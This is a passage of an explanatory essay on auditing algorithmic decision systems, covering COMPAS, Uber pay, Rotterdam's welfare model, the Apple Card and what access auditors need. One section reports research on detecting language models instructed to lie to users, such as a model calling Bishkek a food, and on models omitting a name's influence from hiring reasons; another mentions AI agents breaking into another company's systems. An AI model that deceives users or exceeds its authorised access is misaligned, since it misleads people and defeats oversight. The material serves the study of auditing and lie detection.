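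The raw data also contain errors. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that scores had been matched to the wrong records in 3.75% of them, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a further processing mistake.

These findings do not explain how COMPAS arrives at a score. ProPublica came closer with a regression, finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high rating than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later behaviour. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers, dismissed the whole report as based on faulty statistics.

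Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to rebuild the formula. The developer's documentation describes a weighted sum in which only being older now and being older at first arrest lower the score. Someone with no record before the current arrest should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula were a weighted sum, these minimum scores would fall in a straight line as age rises.

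The minimum COMPAS score falls with age along a curve. In the underlying score, which COMPAS converts to the 1–10 scale, the minimum dropped by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The COMPAS documentation therefore appears to be wrong, or at least misleading.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race hardly helped, reducing the typical error of their most accurate method from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, and that ProPublica had wrongly assumed that age has a straight-line effect. That criticism isn't quite fair, because ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands. But the bands are crude, and race could still have picked up the effect of factors neither team could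 observe.

Rudin and colleagues list 40 questionnaire items that feed the two scores they studied. They had data on only 15, and on none of the items about work, education or drug use. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder of the scores, so something else must matter a great deal. They say nobody outside Equivant, the company behind the scores, can verify their hypotheses. Outsiders have also got the number of inputs wrong. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* complains that one study put it at 137, when most of those items don't enter the risk score.

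Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake afterwards, but according to Rudin and colleagues, he couldn't get the decision changed because the formula was secret and he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. An auditor with the formula could have checked by comparing his scores with the wrong and corrected information.

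### Uber's pay, from the drivers' own data

Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each British fare. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. It also stopped showing drivers what their passengers had paid.

Drivers could still get that figure by using their right of access under data protection law. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group, made the requests for them, and *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) pooled the data from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data came as 40 to 45 files, and no trip number linked a fare to the matching payment, so the researchers paired them by time. Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure.

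Uber had said that its cut remained stable. The mean was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half.

The average also understated Uber's share of the total money, because Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose a driver gets £9 of a £10 fare and £24 of a £40 fare. Uber's cuts are 10% and 40%, which average 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 after the change. They adjusted drivers' pay for inflation but don't mention doing so for this figure, and British prices rose a lot in between.

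Uber drivers' average hourly pay, counting the time they spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Of 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The study could not establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and the drivers who volunteered may have been unhappier with Uber than most. The researchers also could not say with any confidence why the 21 drivers did better. Experience and hours worked made no clear difference.

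The pay rule is still unknown. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. One trained on 2022 scored far below zero on 2023, but one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. So Uber's new rule is regular enough to imitate. But as with the imitations of Amazon's rankings, accurate predictions don't reveal which facts the real system weighs.

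The best evidence of Uber's purpose came from its chief executive, who told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on how drivers behave. In the airline case, the best evidence of purpose had similarly come from Robert Crandall. A driver who makes an access request can now learn how Uber split a particular fare, but not why it chose that split.

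### Rotterdam's list of suspects

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked recipients. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom working with *WIRED* magazine, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests about such systems in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model, along with the source code. It refused to release the training data but had accidentally left them in the code of a web page of charts that it sent to the journalists. It also withheld the labels showing who in the data had broken the rules.

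Lighthouse Reports had the model, so it could run the paired test on everyone in the training data at once. The journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group. Changing everyone's Dutch from strong to poor made them about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group.

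The same method separated the effect of being a parent from the effects of traits that accompany it. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the high-risk share rose to only 1.09 times its normal level. Most of the gap therefore came from other facts about parents, such as their past relationships.

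That explains well what the model did. It is less certain why the model learned to do it, though the training data contain some strong clues. Age was by far the most important input, and young people scored highest, yet only 52 of the 12,707 people in the data were under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880. The city had also chosen many of its earlier investigations through anonymous tips or themes, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the model may have learned whom officials used to suspect. Without the labels, the journalists couldn't confirm this or find out whether the high-scoring groups broke the rules more often.

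Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had suspended the model in 2021, after the city's Court of Audit warned of biased outcomes. The source code contained a script for detecting this kind of bias, but the city confirmed nobody had used it.

Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how the journalists also let Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old, enter her own details into their reconstruction of the model. The model had picked her for investigation in 2021, and investigators had found no wrongdoing. She started with the profile of an average person, which scored 0.348. The score rose when she entered that she had no plan for finding work, and fell when she entered that she had lived in her home for 20 years. Changing the sex to female raised it from somewhere above 0.4 to 0.512. With her son and her divorce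 included, her final score was 0.643, which counted as high risk.

Across the dataset, changing a person's sex from male to female in the data raised the score by only about 0.02 on average. For Ceelie the effect was apparently several times larger, because the effect of sex in the model depends on the other facts about a person. Anyone relying on the average alone would have told her that being a woman made almost no difference to her score.

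Her explanation is still approximate. The size of each step depends on the order in which she entered the facts, and some of the 315 inputs were caseworkers' judgments of things like her appearance. Any inputs she couldn't supply would have stayed at the average.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

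*Report on Apple Card Investigation* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2021) describes an inquiry with far more access than any journalist could expect. The Department, which supervises the bank behind the card, read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Using a regression analysis, it found no violation of fair lending law and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The report's description of the analysis doesn't list those characteristics or give the size of any remaining gap, so an outsider can't check the conclusion.

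Unlike the other four audits, this one also examined individual decisions. For every person who had complained to the Department, the bank identified the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments. The Department judged that these decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy and that none of the factors was unlawful. It also found that spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

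The bank was able to explain its decisions to the Department, whose account doesn't describe it explaining them to the customers. Apple's customer service couldn't tell the entrepreneur why the limits differed, and American law didn't require an answer, since a lender must explain a refusal but not a low limit. The Department criticised this lack of transparency.

Apple and the bank later published more about how they set credit terms. They also launched a programme that gives some rejected applicants steps to follow to get the card. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had been approved by the time of the report. The steps are close to a counterfactual explanation and come with a promise of approval, which is more than most lenders offer.

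### Causes, patterns and personal reasons

| System | What the auditors had | What they could explain | Did people learn their own reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health algorithm | Inputs, scores, target and later health | The cause of the racial gap | No sign of it |
| COMPAS | Scores and public records | A pattern, and a guess at part of the formula | No |
| Uber's pay | Drivers' own records | A pattern | Only how Uber split each fare |
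| Rotterdam's model | Model, code and unlabelled training data | The effect of each input | Approximately, in Ceelie's case |
| Apple Card | The bank's records, data and answers | Individual decisions, and no unlawful pattern | The regulator did |

Obermeyer and colleagues came closest to identifying a cause. They compared what the software was trained to predict with an independent measure of health, and didn't need to read its internal weights. Lighthouse Reports had the complete model but not the labels, so it could show what raised a score but not whether the higher score was justified. ProPublica knew who had reoffended but not how COMPAS had calculated their scores.

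The clearest answer any affected person received came from his own files, not from an audit. A Rotterdam man whom Pulitzer Center calls Oran spent three years fighting a fraud accusation before he cleared his name in June 2021. He didn't learn from the case why the city had investigated him, so he requested his files while it was still going on. They contained his risk scores, which were among the top 15%, and the facts behind them, including his postcode and a history of depression. They also showed that the city had chosen him because it was investigating single men, not because the algorithm had selected him.

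Oran could not have learned that by testing the model, because the reason was in the city's records. But his files would not have shown that the model marked people down for poor Dutch. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that people harmed by Rotterdam's system could begin to understand how it failed only because reporters had spent nearly two years obtaining it.

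### Can an audit approve the wrong goal?

An auditor tests a system against some standard, so a system that does the wrong thing accurately may pass. The health algorithm would have passed an audit that checked only whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, because it did so at every level of risk.

In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would carry out basic audits for "a parity of predictions" before a product reached patients. The algorithm in question already had parity in what it predicted, so such audits work only if the auditor also asks whether the algorithm is predicting the right thing.

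COMPAS has a similar weakness, which neither ProPublica's statistics nor the developer's could expose because both counted a new arrest as reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the scores will reflect that difference, and checking them against arrests will make them look accurate. In Rotterdam, the label for fraud covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so even a model that predicted the label perfectly would have led to investigations of people who had misread a form. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that examining the model's categories would have revealed its biases before it produced any scores.

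In the Apple Card inquiry, the standard came from the law. Comparing women with men who have equivalent credit histories treats credit history as a fair basis for lending, even when a wife's history is thin because the mortgage is in her husband's name. The Department evidently saw this difficulty, because in the same report that cleared the bank it called unequal access to credit a systemic problem and said that both credit scoring and the laws against discrimination needed strengthening.

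The objection is therefore correct about audits that take the target for granted, which are probably the easiest kind to commission. But it doesn't apply to all audits. The health algorithm's auditors could catch its mistake because they had medical records as well as bills. Someone auditing the invented bank would likewise need to know more than who missed a payment, such as who eventually repaid the loan.

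Even then, the evidence may not settle what the goal should be. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. The patients their cost model ranked highest went on to account for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the illness model's top-ranked patients. A hospital can use those figures to see what it would give up by putting the sickest patients first, but it still has to decide whether to do so. Ceelie and Oran have the more basic objection that they don't want the city to use an algorithm to judge vulnerable people at all, however accurate it is.

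## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor measuring whether a bank approves one group less often than another needs many decisions but gains little from looking inside the model. An auditor trying to catch a company that misreports its model's answers needs to see more than those answers. Finding out why a bank built its model in a certain way takes data and documents. Companies resist sharing any of this. Some audit methods are meant to check a model without revealing it, but they explain very little.

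### Is it enough to send queries?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Many different models can fit the same training data, the same description of the training procedure, or the same plan of a model's components without its parameters. Two banks could train models on the same past loans and end up refusing different people, so an auditor has to query the finished model to find out what will happen to an applicant.

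Queries are also practical. The bank can keep its parameters private, and the auditor can test invented applicants before the bank refuses any real ones. The same test works on a replacement model if the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. In that comparison, an auditor who also has the parameters can both crash-test the car and inspect every part of it.

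Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing a system only through its inputs and outputs misses too much. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and will probably overlook rare failures. The auditor also can't examine the parts separately, for example to tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

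Casper and colleagues are especially doubtful about black-box explanations. Many of these methods alter the inputs and attribute the decision to whichever ones seemed to change the output, but they often fail to identify the real cause. This criticism applies more to attribution scores and surrogate models than to a simple paired query, which shows whether changing one entry changed the decision.

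White-box access offers other kinds of evidence. For example, an auditor may want to show that a chatbot doesn't pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a separate classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could test a bank's model for information about applicants' sex in the same way. In both cases, a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed.

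The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal developers' intentions and that auditors often need more than queries. The papers differ mainly over how much more. Cen and Alur think auditors seldom need access to everything a company did to build its model, because a regulator with many systems to check can't tailor its tests to each one. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny required, and they want auditors to state how much access they had. How much white-box access helps explain a decision also depends on the model. Anyone can read the invented scoring rule, but the parameters of a large neural network are billions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

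Companies object that more access would expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses. While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The concern about leaks is better supported. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data from models and to work out some of their internal characteristics, so even the minimum access that Cen and Alur propose carries some risk.

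Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely on the company's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or having them work in a secure room at its offices. Nuclear inspectors already work on site. However, nobody has yet designed remote access that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

For now, an auditor's access can be narrow even after a serious incident. After AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

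### What more data can and can't replace

If a bank won't let an auditor inspect its model, the auditor might ask for records of more decisions instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how well more data can make up for less access by simulating audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power.

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. For every combination of resources, they trained the probe to do one auditing task and measured how well it did on new cases, repeating this for 64 runs. They measured data by the number of queries or recorded answers, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

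A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which calculates a list of numbers from the layer before it. With the least access, the probe received only the model's final answer. With more access, it also received the score or probabilities behind that answer, and then the numbers from the hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output.

The results can be drawn as level curves, each joining the combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Suppose an auditor could measure the bank's approval gap equally well from 1,000 decisions alone or from 300 decisions with their scores. Both combinations would lie on the same curve, and the bank could keep the scores private by handing over another 700 decisions. If the auditor needed 1,000 decisions with or without the scores, the scores would not help with that task.

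The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, to cover a wide range of gaps. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Full access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, and with 100 queries and a large probe, the decisions alone were enough for an accurate estimate. This makes sense because a gap in approval rates is a fact about the decisions, and the auditor's main difficulty is having too few of them.

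In the next task, the developer sometimes reported the answer its model had given to a different input, and the probe had to spot these false reports. Goyal and colleagues used another 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only the decisions scored about 0.5, whatever their size or number of queries, because a false "refuse" looks exactly like a true one. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but that includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than guessing. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only for probes with access to more than the decision.

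### Catching a language model in a lie

For the last task, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They took the models' recorded replies to questions about whether simple statements were true. In some cases, the model had been instructed to deceive the user, and this instruction was hidden from the probe. For instance, one model told to lie about whether Bishkek is a city replied that it was a type of Kyrgyz food.

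These are the average scores of the largest probes across the four models:

| What the probe saw | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of its words | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe with 1,800 replies and no word probabilities scored 0.85, the same as one with 560 replies and the probabilities, so a company could make up for withholding the probabilities by supplying about three times as many replies. But more replies couldn't make up for withholding the first hidden layer. Even with 3,000 replies, a probe without that layer did slightly worse than one with the layer and only 100 replies. The deeper layers added very little. With 3,000 replies, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by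 at most 0.035.

These are averages, and the number of replies an auditor needs at each level of access depends on the model. For Mistral's model, 3,000 replies with word probabilities were as useful as 180 replies with access to a hidden layer. A regulator that set its access rules by testing one model could therefore ask for too much or too little from another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. One new kind involved multiple-choice questions from users who said they wanted to cause harm, where the model lied by picking a different answer from its usual one. On these, the probes scored 0.49 for Meta's model and 0.47 for Mistral's, no better than guessing. Probes given only the text and word probabilities scored 0.57 and 0.56. Extra access made the results worse here, probably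 because the hidden layers let the probes learn details specific to the lies they trained on.

A detector trained on lies that models were instructed to tell may well miss an uninstructed omission in a language model's stated reasons for rejecting a job applicant. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, for example, the models didn't mention the influence of a candidate's name, though nobody had told them to hide it.

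### How far the simulations apply

The researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor doesn't. They trained their fairness probe on 1,155 models whose gaps they had already measured, but someone auditing a bank's lending system wouldn't have a thousand measured copies of it. The classifiers were also tiny, and their data were artificial. Other auditing methods might do better with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. The level curves are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of the 64 runs on the test data.

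The study also leaves out documents, and none of its three tasks requires the auditor to give a reason. Its results are therefore better evidence about how much access auditors need to detect a problem than about how much they need to explain one. They still show that a general rule such as "auditors need white-box access" is too crude, since access to hidden layers was nearly useless for one task and essential for another.

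### When the data arrive incomplete

An auditor who can't query a system has to rely on records, and organisations often remove or alter information before sharing the records, usually to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much this harms audits. They trained one model to predict reoffending by about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict which of about 222,000 New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then audited both models for racial gaps, using complete data and several kinds of degraded data.

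Audits worked surprisingly well when the auditor received only counts of each group's correct and incorrect predictions, with random noise added to hide whether any particular person was in the data. At a moderate privacy setting, the noise shifts each count by about two people on average. If the bank approved 240 of 400 applicants, the auditor might see 242, which changes the approval rate by half a percentage point. With the full samples, every estimate at this setting fell within the range that Zaccour and colleagues obtained from complete data.

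In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to analyse the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and the results served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

Audits that relied on individual records became unreliable more easily. In one set of tests on the parole data, the true gap was 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong racial group as disadvantaged. With samples of 500, 25% did. Auditors who had to run incomplete records through the model also got unreliable results when only two or three of the least important inputs were missing for health insurance, or five to seven for parole. Auditors may never learn that an input is missing, though they can see when a sample is small.

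Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, did worst. Consultants and others have promoted it as a way to share data safely. When the model had a large racial gap, fewer than 1% of the estimates from synthetic data fell within the correct range. One generator, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whether the real gap was large or small. Zaccour and colleagues had created the large gaps by reassigning people's race in the data, but synthetic data also hid the smaller gaps that existed without this change.

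A bank that wants to protect its customers' privacy can publish noisy totals, which an auditor can use to find a gap but which are much less useful for explaining it. For example, comparing recent movers only with other recent movers requires individual records that include time at address. Zaccour and colleagues likewise recommend totals for initial checks and detailed records for investigating how a bias arises.

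### Tracing a cause to the people who built the system

Training data can suggest where a pattern came from. The shortage of young people in Rotterdam's data, for instance, was a clue to why its welfare model scored them so high. But data alone can't confirm the explanation, because another model trained on the same records might have behaved differently. The auditor needs to observe the pattern in the finished model, find something in the data that could have produced it and, ideally, retrain the model with that aspect of the data changed. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they trained three health models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict.

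Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, code, documentation, internal test results and information about how an organisation uses a system. Design documents may record why developers chose one option over another. Internal test results show what the company already knew about a fault and how it responded.

Around 2017, for example, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts in its news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". According to Cen and Alur, the company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. With enough queries, an outsider might have noticed that posts that made people angry ranked highly. An auditor with the formula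 could have seen the fivefold weight at once and asked the company to justify it.

Companies closely guard how they train their models. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, since it is close to a recipe for making another one. But an auditor rarely needs all the details. To explain why a bank's lending model penalises people who move often, the auditor could ask what the model predicts, which past loans it learned from and who approved the inputs. The bank could answer those questions without revealing enough for someone to copy its model.

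### When the auditee behaves differently under audit

One advantage of black-box audits, according to Cen and Alur, is that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the audited model is the same one used to decide about applicants, and it doesn't change after the audit. A company that knows what an auditor will examine may behave better there than elsewhere.

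Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out how much an auditor can guarantee when a company must stand by the answers it gave the auditor but may change its other decisions afterwards. They assume the company says what type of model it uses. The auditor wants to know how far the gap between two groups' approval rates could change after the audit.

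If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, the difference between the highest and lowest possible gap is

2 − (share of group 1 tested) − (share of group 2 tested)

The gap can run from −1, when the bank approves everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1, to 1, when it does the opposite. Suppose the bank has 4,000 applicants from each group, and the auditor tests 400 of each and finds approval rates of 60% in group 1 and 52% in group 2. The formula gives a range of possible gaps with a width of 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8. Depending on how the bank treats the other 7,200 people, the true gap could be anywhere from 91 percentage points in favour of group 1 to 89 points in favour of group 2.

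The statistical interval in the earlier example, calculated from the same numbers, ran from 1 to 15 points. It was much narrower because it relied on the assumption that the bank treats everyone else as it treated the sample. The wider range doesn't rely on that assumption, so it includes the worst the bank could do, even things no bank would want to do.

The formula depends only on the shares tested, not on which applicants the auditor picks. So for very flexible models, no way of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than picking people at random from each group.

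Simpler models are easier to audit, because each answer limits what the model's other answers can be. Godinot and colleagues tested four types of model on three datasets and found that the versions that predicted new cases best, which an honest company would presumably choose, were mostly easy to audit. But the versions hardest to audit were usually less accurate by under 1 percentage point, so regulators can't rely on the pursuit of accuracy to keep models auditable. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or some form of certificate from the company.

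Later work has mostly confirmed these limits while finding ways to catch some manipulation. According to *Fairness Auditing* (2026), some manipulation is unavoidable unless the auditor can check nearly every decision that might change, and additional checks help less and less. Auditors also face a trade-off between choosing the cases that best prevent later changes and choosing those that measure the model's fairness most accurately. In the paper's experiments, though, the fairness gap moved much less after an audit than the worst case allows.

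Auditors do better when they have information the company doesn't control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows that auditors can detect manipulation more reliably if they have prior knowledge to compare the company's answers with. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates the least a company would have to alter to pass a fairness test, and uses that amount to calculate the chance that the company would be caught.

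In a hypothetical case, if a bank had to falsify 5% of its answers to pass, and the auditor already knew the true answers for 60 randomly chosen applicants, the chance of finding at least one false answer would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The bank must not know which 60 they are. According to the paper, its method doesn't prevent all manipulation, and a pass may mean little for other people if the test cases don't represent them.

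None of these methods covers what a company does after a single audit ends. An auditor can at least resubmit the files of people the bank has already refused and check whether the model still refuses them. If it accepts some of them, that wouldn't prove bad faith, since banks update their models, but the audit's findings don't explain those refusals until someone accounts for the difference.

### Proving a property without revealing the model

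Cryptography lets an auditor check some facts about a model while the company keeps the model secret. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model. The code reveals nothing useful about the model, but the company can't later substitute a different model without detection, because it wouldn't match the code. The company then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that a particular statement about the committed model is true without learning anything else about it.

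The bank might prove, for example, that its model's approval rates for two groups in a given set of applications differ by less than 5 percentage points, without showing the auditor the rule. Godinot and colleagues like certificates because they take little computation to check, even if they take a lot to produce, so the company does most of the computing. They mention Confidential-PROFITT, a method for certifying that a company trained its decision trees fairly. Cryptography can also keep the auditor's queries secret. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* discusses protocols that let the auditor test a committed model this way, so the company can't prepare for the queries.

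Such a proof establishes only the stated claim. It doesn't show that the applications were real or typical, or that 5 points is an acceptable gap. It also doesn't show that the bank uses the committed model for its actual decisions, unless each decision comes with its own proof. The maker of the health algorithm could have proved that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but that wouldn't have shown whether cost was the right thing to predict.

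A zero-knowledge proof also explains little because it is designed to reveal nothing beyond the statement being proved. Someone who learns that the bank's gap is below 5 points doesn't learn which facts the model weighs or what would have changed an applicant's result.

The bank could, however, back up an explanation with a proof. If it told the refused applicant that an income of $40,000 would have been enough, it could attach a proof that the committed model approves her file with that income and no other changes. She could then rely on the statement without seeing the formula, which would partly address the Vienna court's worry that a scoring company could give false information. The bank would still choose which counterfactual to prove.

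## Who should carry out the audit?

A bank's own staff are best placed to find out why its lending model works as it does, but outsiders can't check what they report. Journalists and university researchers can publish what they find, but they may never see the model. Lawmakers have mostly compromised by having the audited company pay an outside firm. New York City tried this with hiring software, and researchers who looked at 391 employers there found 18 published audits. In 2026 California and the White House also turned to outside auditors, but mainly to check companies' internal controls rather than to explain individual decisions, such as why a bank refused an applicant.

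### The company's own staff

Most outside audits start after a system has made decisions about people. Internal auditors can find faults before launch, read the design documents and talk to the people who wrote them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight colleagues, several of them at Google, describes a procedure that uses these advantages. The auditors establish what a product is for and whom it could harm, work out who made which choices, and collect the documents that should exist. Then they test the system and compare the results with the company's stated principles before the company decides whether to launch it.

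At the bank, auditors following this procedure would ask who decided to predict missed payments and what alternatives they had considered.

Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and regard internal audits as only one of several checks a company needs. The German Marshall Fund adds that a company can use an internal audit to claim that its system meets a legal or ethical standard when nobody outside the company can verify the claim. Separating the auditors from the developers, as American bank supervisors suggested in their guidance on models, helps a little.

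An honest, thorough internal audit also carries a legal risk for the company, because it may uncover evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. Le Merrer and co-authors, whom the German Marshall Fund cites, would therefore protect companies from liability for what their internal audits find. This might make auditors more candid with their managers, but it could also weaken the applicant's case even when the audit has found evidence that supports it.

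An internal audit can still be useful to the public if the company publishes it. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool seemed to favour white faces over Black ones and women over men. Twitter later confirmed this, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature. The company's staff had the means to measure the bias. But Twitter could have kept the result to itself, and internal audits are usually meant for management.

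### Firms the auditee pays

An audit firm hired by a bank can sign a confidentiality agreement and see records that the bank would never give a newspaper. It can also bring experience from other clients and repeat the same test every year. But the bank chooses and pays the firm, agrees the scope with it, and often decides who may read the report. If the bank presents a weak or narrow audit as proof that its system has no problems, it is engaging in "audit-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment.

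The best-known dispute of this kind concerns HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue hired an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and announced in January 2021 that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the report, objected that it covered only ready-made tests for people early in their careers. It hadn't examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked, which HireVue said it had stopped using. The German Marshall Fund notes that people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report on HireVue's website.

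The complaint was about how HireVue publicised a narrow audit. A rejected applicant who saw the announcement couldn't have told whether the audit covered the test she had taken. The nondisclosure agreement made the complaint harder to settle, but none of this shows that the auditor did poor work.

Auditors can be harsh on a company that pays them. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report called some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook published it, but its chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. The German Marshall Fund accepts that these auditors were independent in spirit, and attributes the failure to their having no set standard to apply and no way to make Facebook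 act.

Better evidence on payment comes from outside technology. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a lending model. Still, letting factories choose and pay their own auditors seems to have been a large part of the problem.

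Financial auditing became stricter gradually. According to the German Marshall Fund, England first required audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no common standards or qualifications. In the United States, independent audits became routine only after the crash of 1929, and Congress created a body to oversee auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Financial auditors can also be held legally liable if they miss misstatements. Algorithmic auditors mostly lack such rules, and holding them liable for missing a fault is hard without agreement on what counts as one.

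Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect traditional auditing firms to win much of the algorithmic auditing business. They warn that these firms' standard procedures, subcontractors and tight deadlines could push out or weaken the more ambitious methods that researchers have developed. If they are right, auditors hired under contract will often check whether a client's paperwork meets a standard but seldom explain what drives the decisions.

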